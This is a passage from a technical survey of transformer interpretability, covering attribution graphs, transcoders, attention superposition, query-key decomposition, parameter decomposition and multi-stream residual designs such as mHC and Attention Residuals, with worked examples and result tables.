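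Suppose a "plural noun" feature at "keys" has strength 4 and writes along $(1, 0)$, so it adds $(4, 0)$ to the stream. Normalisation divides this by 2, and a head at "cabinet" reads it with an attention weight of ½, which leaves $(1, 0)$. The head's OV matrix turns that into $(0, 4)$, and the next normalisation divides it by 2 to give $(0, 2)$. A "plural verb next" feature that reads along $(0, 3)$ receives 6 through this edge. If its other edges add up to −2, its total input is 4. With the attention patterns and normalisation scales held fixed, halving the first feature's strength would halve the edge to 3 and lower the total to 1. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that turns a feature's total input into its strength.

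Ordinary transcoders work for this too. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used them to build such graphs for models that also take images as input. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for building graphs of open-weight models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions of the work, carried out by researchers from five organisations.

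### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out "Texas" first, or memorised that "Austin" often follows such words.

In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which supported features for saying "Austin". "Capital" features activated features for saying the name of some capital, and these also supported "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt, so a record of what the model copied from where would not include it.

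The researchers then tested the graph on the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time, setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

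In a more specific test, they took the "California" features from a version of the prompt that had "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the shortcut alone had determined the answer, changing the state would not have changed it. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that such features fit less naturally into this mechanism.

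### Why addition needs an intermediate step

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Haiku completes "36+59=". The graph had separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. In the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a "6 + 9" feature, which activated features for answers ending in 5.

The "6 + 9" step is necessary because of how a single unit works. A unit might add one number for the first digit and another for the second, and be active if the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its totals for the first two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for the other two. So no single unit can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the digits. The model has to combine particular digits first, and it does so at the position of the equals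 sign, after attention has brought the digits there.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. These interventions confirm that the last digit has its own path, but they don't show that the researchers understand every step along it.

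### What the graphs leave out

These examples are successes the researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

The largest gap is attention. Like the path expansion, a graph takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain an induction head. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph for Haiku showed only that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because the letter B stood beside the right option, but not how the model identified 1945 as right.

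The tests have the same gap, because Ameisen and colleagues also held attention patterns fixed while changing features. Some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because their method fixes the layers up to a chosen point, so direct effects before that point have to match. Changes in the model's answer, such as the change to "Sacramento", are better evidence.

The graphs predict individual effects moderately well. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the model. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

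A graph is also valid only for its own prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. This feature splitting makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

### Unwanted connections between features

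A description that holds for every prompt would have to use the fixed connections between features, which are virtual weights between one feature's write direction and another's read direction. Superposition affects these weights too, since two features that never occur together can be strongly connected merely because they share a small stream. Such connections are interference weights if they don't improve the model's predictions.

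The "utions" entry in the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* was one of these. Turner and colleagues also replaced that model's MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. One feature responds to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest connections raised the logits of Arabic-script tokens. The largest connections made sense for another feature, which responds to Chinese text.

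Removing the 85% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by 0.07 nats, but still left about 50 million connections for a one-layer model. Keeping only 1% of the connections, roughly the size of the original model, seriously damaged its predictions.

A better way of choosing which connections to remove probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, though often by very little. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% provide 99%. They conclude that the problem is the choice of features, and that a simpler description of the same model would need different units.

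### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition looks for those units in the model's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

The remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. Merullo and colleagues' singular value decomposition has the same form, but here a matrix can have more pieces than dimensions, and training selects the pieces by their effect on the model's output.

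For every position in a text, a separate network predicts how important each piece is, from 0 to 1. Training keeps these values as low as possible while requiring the output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant pieces are weakened or removed, in any combination. Since nobody can test every combination, the method tests random ones and searches for the most damaging ones. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both would do no harm, but removing only one would, so both count as important.

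The same requirement works against feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced one general piece with ten narrow ones and marked only one as important at a time. Some combinations would leave the other nine switched on, and their outputs would add up to something far too large. When the method was allowed eight times as many pieces, it still used only about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra features they were given.

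Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Each position needed 205 pieces on average, about 2% of those in use. Unlike a transcoder, the method also splits the query and key matrices, so it can describe how an attention pattern arises. Most of the pieces in those matrices spanned several heads.

The weak point is how much of the model's performance the important pieces preserve:

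| Pieces left in the model | Loss | Share of training after which the original was equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The model kept its general behaviour but lost much of what it had learned late in training. Combinations deliberately chosen to be harmful did more damage. The output differed from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for such a combination, and by 25 nats after 160 steps. However, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable either.

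With standard training, the pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods for the same objective. Turner and colleagues also expect the pieces to interfere with each other, because they too pass information through a stream with fewer dimensions than there are pieces.

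## Can movement and computation be decomposed together?

Movement and computation can be partly decomposed together if the description uses features that travel between positions instead of heads or tokens. Researchers have trained replacements for attention layers in which each unit detects a property at one position, carries it to others through a mixture of heads, and writes a fixed direction at the destination. Most of these replacements take the model's attention patterns as given. Explaining the patterns requires decomposing the attention scores too, which has so far worked mainly on single prompts and selected heads.

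### One movement, several heads

The path expansion gives every head its own term, as if each head performed one kind of movement. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that heads share movements, much as neurons share features. A model with more kinds of movement than heads could spread each kind over several heads and use each head for several kinds. A single head's attention pattern would then blend several movements, and a given movement would be visible only in the combined patterns of several heads.

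Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) illustrates this with a toy model. The researchers generated five "true" attentional features, each with a sparse attention pattern $A_i$ and a fixed, sparse OV matrix $W_i$. The model had only two heads, and its target was the combined output of all five features, followed by a ReLU. It learned a single table of numbers and used it to mix the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

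Write $m_i$ for the two numbers that assign feature $i$ to the two heads. Before the ReLU, multiplying out the heads gives:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_i m_{ih} A_i\Big) \otimes \Big(\sum_j m_{jh} W_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\; A_i \otimes W_j$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the intended movements. In every other term, information meant for one feature travels along another feature's route. If the five vectors $m_i$ had length 1 and were evenly spaced around a circle, this interference would have a strength of 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the rest. Interference does little harm if the patterns and matrices are sparse, because most of the unwanted products are then zero, and the ReLU can remove negative results.

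The trained model arranged its five features much as networks do when they store more features than they have dimensions. Superposition mostly did not appear when the OV matrices were dense. However, the toy model is given its attention patterns and can subtract one from another, whereas a real head's softmax produces only positive weights. Heads could share movements in this way, but the experiment cannot show whether a language model's heads do.

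### The multi-token transcoder

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, applied the same idea to a real model. An ordinary transcoder reads and writes at one position. Their multi-token transcoder works on a whole text:

1. At each source position, an encoder reads the stream and computes the strength of every feature, as in a sparse autoencoder.
2. Each feature has a learned list of weights, one per head, which mixes the layer's real attention patterns into a single pattern for that feature. The mix can also include an identity pattern, in which each position reads only itself.
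3. The mixed pattern carries the feature's strength from the source positions to the destination.
4. At the destination, a decoder multiplies the strength that arrives by the feature's output direction, and adds up the results for all features.

Let $f_i(s)$ be the strength of feature $i$ at source position $s$, $\lambda_{ir}$ its weight on head $r$, $\lambda_{i0}$ its weight on the identity pattern, and $d_i$ its output direction. With $\delta_{ts}$ equal to 1 when $t = s$ and 0 otherwise, the prediction at position $t$ is:

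$$z_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t}\Big(\lambda_{i0}\,\delta_{ts} + \sum_r \lambda_{ir}\, a^{r}_{ts}\Big) f_i(s), \qquad \hat y_t = \sum_i z_i(t)\, d_i$$

Suppose a "plural noun" feature has strength 4 at "keys". One head attends from "cabinet" to "keys" with an attention weight of 0.6, and another does so with a weight of 0.2. If the feature's weights on these heads are 0.5 and 1, the combined attention is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. This carries a strength of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ to "cabinet", where the decoder adds twice the feature's output direction.

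The training loss penalises prediction errors and feature strengths. The target can be the attention output alone or the whole residual stream after the layer, including what the MLP layer adds. If the target is the whole residual stream, a single feature can move information to a new position and transform it as an MLP layer would.

### What the features moved

Jermyn and colleagues trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments shared at a lab meeting.

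Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on the known induction heads. Another common type read information from the current token and subtracted the previous token's, which is possible because a feature's weights on the heads can be negative. The researchers didn't know what this type was for.

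When the transcoder's target was the whole residual stream after the layer, many features read only their own position. They moved no information between positions and behaved like units of an MLP layer. Far fewer features did this when the target was the attention output alone, but some remained, so the heads themselves appear to do some purely local computation. A routing account cannot describe these features, but the transcoder describes them in the same form as the features that move information.

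To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the unrestricted version's error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They considered this moderate evidence of superposition, but there may be a simpler explanation. If two heads copy the same information, one from nearby positions and the other from distant ones, one unrestricted feature can cover both. The restricted version needs two features, even though each head is easy to understand by itself.

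The researchers also trained autoencoders on value vectors, which contain the information the heads can copy. They used layers 4 and 10, where they had found the clearest induction heads. A single autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same overall error. They took this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

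But if the stream carries the same features from layer 4 to layer 10, separate autoencoders count each feature twice, which would explain the factor of two. Value vectors also depend only on the source position, before any attention weight applies. The result is therefore good evidence that heads in both layers can copy the same features, but weaker evidence that the layers jointly perform a single movement.

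A simpler method trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of an attention layer. When Jermyn and colleagues added the autoencoder's features to attribution graphs, the graphs showed at which layer and position attention wrote something. This helped less than they hoped, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess. Attention-output features also aren't tied to a fixed set of heads, and their activation strengths describe only the destination position.

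### Do real heads share movements?

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces attention layers with Lorsa, which has thousands of small heads, only a few of them active at a time. Each head reads the stream along one direction and writes along one direction. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. For Pythia-160M, it used about 6,000 heads per layer instead of the original 12, with 64 active per token.

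The researchers then counted how many of the original heads accounted for 90% of each small head's output. About half of the small heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two and a quarter from three or more. These figures come from the paper's appendix, but its main text says that only about 25% of the small heads come from several original heads. In one example, two original heads contributed almost equally to a small head that predicts "you" by induction. Both were induction heads, so the movement was visible in both.

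Bushnaq and colleagues found another kind of sharing by decomposing the weights. In their four-layer model, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix together produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention in all the heads that normally showed it, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. The heads seem to read largely different parts of the stream, so they may share one rule for which tokens to attend to while carrying different information, though the evidence that the information differs is weak.

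Luger, Kamath and colleagues (May 2026) set a stricter standard for attention superposition in *HeadVis*. They looked for behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear in several heads together. They suspected that such cases exist but had no confirmed example in a real language model. The previous-token behaviour in Bushnaq and colleagues' model would not qualify, since it is visible in the patterns of individual heads.

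A head that seems to do unrelated jobs isn't necessarily an example either. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, and it also links each line break to an earlier one. A head can write to dozens of dimensions, so its output alone may be enough for later layers to distinguish these jobs. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them.

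These findings don't settle how many heads a unit should span. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) makes the opposite choice from Jermyn and colleagues. Its transcoder for the image model CLIP has a separate encoder for each head to stop the heads from becoming entangled.

### Where a head reads and what it carries

Mathematically, a head's attention pattern and OV matrix are separate factors, and any pattern can be combined with any matrix. Training may still pair particular patterns with particular matrices, because attending to a position helps only if the head copies something useful from it.

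Jermyn and colleagues looked for such pairing by comparing features trained on both parts jointly to features trained without regard to movement. First they took ordinary autoencoder features and passed each through the head that moved it most in the given text. The multi-token transcoder's features looked only slightly cleaner than these. Then they trained an encoder only to reconstruct the stream, and a separate decoder to predict the attention layer's output from the encoder's features, using one head per feature. This version did better than a single-head transcoder only when very few features were active and the error was high. Otherwise it was about as good or substantially worse, and its features were harder to interpret.

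The researchers concluded that where a head reads and what it carries are probably coupled. But the second comparison can't isolate that coupling, because an encoder trained for the prediction task should usually beat one trained for a different task even without any coupling.

Other results suggest that the degree of coupling varies. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, one piece of the key matrix responds to "it" and another mainly to "there". Both pieces help verbs such as "is" attend back to these words. The same four pieces of the value matrix are most often active with either key piece, but a fifth tends to be active only with the "there" piece. The information the heads carry therefore depends partly on which match made them attend to the word.

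An induction head can come close to full separation. Luger and colleagues describe one in Haiku that works on rhymes. From the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and copies it. This is ordinary induction, except that the head matches sounds instead of tokens.

Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by their mix of heads and found a smooth range of group sizes. If the features fell into distinct families, such as narrow skip-trigrams and broad copying, there should have been many small groups and a few large ones. Luger and colleagues point out that a unit with only one output direction may therefore split a broad copying behaviour into many features.

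Splitting can also reveal something that a head's pattern hides. He and colleagues examined how Llama-3.1-8B completes "36+62=". Three small heads in the replacement carry information about the first number to the last position:

| Small head | Property of the first number |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 27 and 43 |
| 2 | Ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 3 | Ends in 6, 7 or 8 |

Only 36 has all three properties. Three more small heads move similar partial descriptions of the second number. An attention pattern could show that the equals sign attended to "36", but not that the heads moved the number there as three partial descriptions.

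### QK diagonalisation

A multi-token transcoder can't explain why a head attends where it does, because it reuses the model's own attention patterns. Lorsa learns new patterns, but its accuracy fell sharply when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than the original heads'. Its patterns are therefore about as hard to explain as the originals. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with transcoders in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, so each attention step in a graph is at least a separate, labelled unit.

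Jermyn and colleagues tried to split the matching itself. In QK diagonalisation, one encoder turns a head's query into a list of feature strengths, and another does the same for its key. The first query feature interacts only with the first key feature, the second only with the second, and so on:

$$\text{score}_{ts} \approx \sum_i f_i(q_t)\, g_i(k_s)$$

Training brings the pattern these scores produce closer to the real one. For instance, a pair of features that stood for surnames would raise the score whenever both the query and the key concerned a surname.

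The method found readable induction features, including one for surnames and one for words about directions in space. But the researchers couldn't match the real patterns closely while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features produced nearly all of the match. The others were inactive or cancelled one another, and adding more features didn't reduce the error. The researchers suspected that single numbers on the two sides can't capture how heads match positions, and turned to features with several dimensions.

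### Explaining a score by pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, dropped the restriction to fixed partners. Sparse autoencoders split the stream at both positions into features with strengths $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $v_j$. Because a score is a product of the two streams, it becomes a sum over all pairs of features:

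$$\text{score}_{ts} = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\,\beta_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

If 100 features are active at each position, the sum has 10,000 pairs, and researchers look at the largest. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already interpreted attention scores inside a feature circuit. Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way to find the heads that matter for each edge of an attribution graph. They placed autoencoders at every layer so that no edge could pass through a chain of heads, but this meant that effects through MLP layers were no longer linear.

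This filled some of the gaps in the earlier graphs for Haiku. In the text with two mentions of "Aunt", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. The researchers removed only the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from these heads' keys. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, partly because other heads started attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped.

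On the question about when the Second World War ended, the heads attended to option B because it carried "correct answer" features. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer as expected. How the model identified 1945 as correct was partly hidden in the error terms.

In another case, Haiku made the comparison in its attention scores. It answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and writes features for a plausible property. Another set does so if they don't match, and writes features for a false statement. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

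When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed to "No". The same heads helped check sums such as $18 + 5 = 23$. As in the one-layer task with X, Y, P and R, a record of the attention patterns would already include the comparison.

Pairs of features can also explain attention to tokens that seem irrelevant. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku that tends to pick out the item that doesn't belong. In 98% of 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in" followed by a country, it attended more from the country to the one foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In an ordinary text about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position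 of that "a", so this is another case of key composition. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

### From scores to patterns

Explaining a score is not enough to explain a pattern, because positions compete in the softmax. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and key into an average, $\bar q$ or $\bar k$, and a part specific to the token, $q'_t$ or $k'_s$:

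$$(\bar q + q'_t)\cdot(\bar k + k'_s) = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q'_t \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k'_s + q'_t \cdot k'_s$$

The first two terms on the right are the same for every source position $s$. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change a softmax, so these terms don't affect the head's attention weights, however large they are. The third term favours certain tokens whatever the query is, and the fourth depends on how the particular query and key match. With rotary position encoding, the first two terms no longer cancel exactly, because the average key's contribution changes with distance.

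*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses scores after the softmax to identify features that specialise in attention. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing positions by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Many attribution graphs, including those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), still hold attention patterns fixed.

### How many dimensions does a match need?

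Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, measured the size of individual matches. They chose a property and collected queries $q$ with keys that match on it, $k_+$, and keys that don't, $k_-$, while keeping other properties balanced. The difference between the average products isolates the property's effect:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_+^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_-^{\top}\big]$$

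A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then shows how many dimensions the match uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads pick out items of a requested category from a list, and each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, used one dimension. When Lee and colleagues swapped the category parts of two keys, much, but not all, of the attention moved from one item to the other.

Other prompts described nine objects in labelled boxes and included a question about which box held one of them, such as the jam. Heads found the box by matching the object's order (the second object belongs to the second box), which usually took two or three dimensions, and by matching its identity, which took nine or ten. Swapping both the order and identity parts between two keys moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

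A single pair of numbers can't capture a match that needs ten dimensions, which may help explain why the simplest form of QK diagonalisation did poorly. These matches still use few of a head's 128 dimensions, so they may be simple enough to interpret. However, Lee and colleagues had to choose in advance which properties to look for, and part of each score remained unexplained. Their method also failed to recover how many dimensions each of two properties had in a toy head with too few dimensions for both.

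A different approach is to train the model to use simpler attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and compared attribution graphs before and after. To account for 90% of the attribution, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. That leaves far fewer attention scores to explain, but the explanations don't necessarily apply to the original model.

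## What changes when a model has several residual streams?

In a model with several residual streams, a position's final state is still a sum of contributions, but learned weights that can differ from token to token scale each contribution. In the main designs, attention is still the only way information moves between positions, because the extra streams stay within their own position. The main change is in how one layer's output reaches later layers.

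### Hyper-connections

An ordinary transformer adds every contribution, with a weight of one, to a single vector. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces that vector with $n$ parallel ones, so the model can learn how strongly to connect layers at different depths.

Count each attention part and each MLP part as one step, and let $X_k$ hold the $n$ streams at one position after step $k$, one per row. The update is:

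$$X_k = B_k X_{k-1} + w_k\, c_k, \qquad c_k = f_k(r_k X_{k-1})$$

The $n$ read weights in $r_k$ combine the streams into one vector of the usual length. The attention or MLP part, $f_k$, turns this vector into a contribution $c_k$. An attention part also uses the combined vectors at earlier positions. The $n$ write weights in $w_k$ set how much of the contribution each stream receives, and the $n \times n$ matrix $B_k$ mixes the old streams. $r_k$, $w_k$ and $B_k$ each have a fixed component and a component that the model computes from the streams at that position. The streams normally start as identical copies of the embedding. With one stream and all weights equal to one, this is the ordinary update.

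In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, most of the 0.027 reduction from all three sets of weights together. But an early contribution passes through every later mixing matrix, and nothing limits the product of these matrices. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the product could amplify a signal by a factor of about 3,000, and the loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps.

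### Constraining the mixing

Xie and colleagues' solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the mixing matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to one. The row constraint makes each new stream a weighted average of the old ones, and the column constraint keeps the sum of the streams unchanged by mixing. Products of such matrices have the same properties, so these hold at any depth.

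The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two released models that use mHC, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their read weights lie between 0 and 1, and their write weights lie between 0 and 2. To get the mixing matrix, each model exponentiates a table of numbers, then rescales its columns and rows 20 times. It rescales the rows last, so they sum to one exactly, while the columns sum to one only approximately.

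The constraint doesn't cover the write weights. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a 314-billion-parameter model with four streams, found that write weights above 1 repeatedly amplified the layers' outputs, producing extreme values. The model's developers therefore lowered the maximum write weight from 2 to 1 during training.

### The sum with several streams

Applying the update repeatedly gives the state after all $K$ steps:

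$$X_K = B_K \cdots B_1\, X_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} B_K \cdots B_{k+1}\, w_k\, c_k$$

Every contribution is still a separate term, but the write weights and all later mixing matrices now multiply it. Adding up the streams removes the mixing matrices, because their columns sum to one. If $h_0$ is the embedding and $\bar w_k$ is the average of the $n$ write weights in step $k$, the average of the streams is:

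$$\bar h_K = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar w_k\, c_k$$

For example, take two streams that both start at $(2, 0)$. Step 1 produces the contribution $(0, 4)$ and writes it with weights 1 and 0.5. Its mixing has no effect because the streams are still identical. In step 2, each stream keeps ¾ of itself and takes ¼ of the other. Step 2 reads only stream 1, produces $(2, 0)$, and writes it with weights 0.5 and 1.5:

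| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| After step 1 | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (4, 6) |
| After the mixing in step 2 | (2, 3.5) | (2, 2.5) | (4, 6) |
| After the write in step 2 | (3, 3.5) | (5, 2.5) | (8, 6) |

Adding the scaled contributions directly gives the same total: $(4, 0) + 1.5 \times (0, 4) + 2 \times (2, 0) = (8, 6)$. Mixing changed how much of the first contribution each stream holds, from 1 and 0.5 to 0.875 and 0.625, but these weights still sum to 1.5. If both new streams had taken ¾ of stream 1 and ¼ of stream 2, the rows would still sum to one but the columns wouldn't, and the final total would be $(8, 7)$.

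The mixing matrices disappear from the total, but they still influence what later layers compute. An earlier step $k$ reaches the input of a later step $\ell$ with the weight

$$r_\ell\, B_{\ell-1} \cdots B_{k+1}\, w_k$$

In the example, step 2 receives the first contribution with a weight of 1. If step 2 had read only stream 2, the weight would have been 0.5, and step 2's output might have been different. In mHC, this weight can fall close to zero but can't become negative. In a routing account, the stream weights add another nonlinear step within each position. If we record them along with the attention patterns, we can still expand an attention-only model into paths, with one extra number for each connection along a path.

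Some designs with several streams do not preserve the streams' total. In *Hyperloop Transformers*, Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026) multiply each stream by its own number between 0 and 1 instead of mixing it with the others. Old contributions therefore shrink with every update, by different amounts in different streams.

### Attention over depth

Attention Residuals, a design from the developers of the Kimi models, drops the running total altogether. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, each layer takes a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs:

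$$x_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \alpha_{ki}\, c_i, \qquad \alpha_{ki} = \operatorname{softmax}_{i<k}\big(q_k \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(c_i)\big), \qquad c_k = f_k(x_k)$$

Here $c_0$ is the embedding. The query $q_k$ is a learned vector shared by all tokens, but the weights still depend on the token because the earlier outputs do. Normalisation stops a long output from getting a higher weight just because it is long, though its length still affects the average.

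This is attention between layers at a single position, so it copies nothing from other positions. The same contribution can have a weight of 0.5 in one layer's input and 0.01 in the next, so no single vector serves as the residual stream for all layers. Each layer's input is a weighted average, so it can't be longer than its longest source, whereas an ordinary residual stream can keep growing with depth.

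Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version. Outputs within a block of layers add up as usual, and each layer attends to the embedding, the totals of finished blocks and the current partial total. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on a released model with 2.8 trillion parameters, lists Attention Residuals as one of the model's two main architectural changes. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the model's 93 layers form eight blocks, so each layer attends to at most nine sources. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version, with four transformer layers per block.

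The depth weights seem to show directly which earlier layers a layer uses. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested this on a 28-layer model with 0.6 billion parameters. In 200 prompts, the model had to look up a value in a short list and choose it from four options. Javadov removed one kind of source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer:

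| Source removed | Average weight in attention parts | Average weight in MLP parts | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.23 | 7.25 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 0.60 | 4.18 |
| Last finished block | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 0.08 | 1.80 |

The embedding mattered most, although it had neither of the two highest weights. Nearly all of its effect came from MLP parts in the first third of the model, and averaging over all layers hides this. Removing the last finished block had almost no effect, perhaps because other sources could replace it. These results come from one small model on an artificial task, but they match what Xu and colleagues proved about attention weights between positions.

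As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary transformer into the same software with a fixed schedule of depth weights. The software displayed weights for this model too, but they came entirely from the schedule.

### Removing streams and restoring them

Another question is how a model's computation is divided among its streams. In *Ablate and Rescue* (March 2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues trained and released a four-stream mHC language model with 781 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large.

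They first ran the model normally, saved the streams and froze the mixing matrices. Then they set two streams to zero at one layer and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Finally, they restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with one stream still removed}}{\text{KL with both streams removed}}$$

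Averaged over the layers, the results were:

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Peng and colleagues concluded that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, since restoring either one undoes most of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 are less equal, because restoring stream 3 recovers about 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. The researchers found no pair in which both streams were needed. Similarity between the streams' vectors didn't predict these differences.

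A recovery near 75% doesn't require one stream to take over when the other is missing, because streams may also be redundant in the sense that they carry much of the same information and are both in use. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two streams pushed the prediction equally far in the same direction, losing one would do a quarter of the damage of losing both, so restoring either would give a recovery of 75%. If they pushed in unrelated directions, each recovery would be 50%. These figures are only a rough guide, since setting a stream to zero isn't a small change. Freezing the mixing matrices also excludes one way for the model to adapt to losing a stream, much as fixed attention patterns did in Elhage and colleagues' test of virtual heads.

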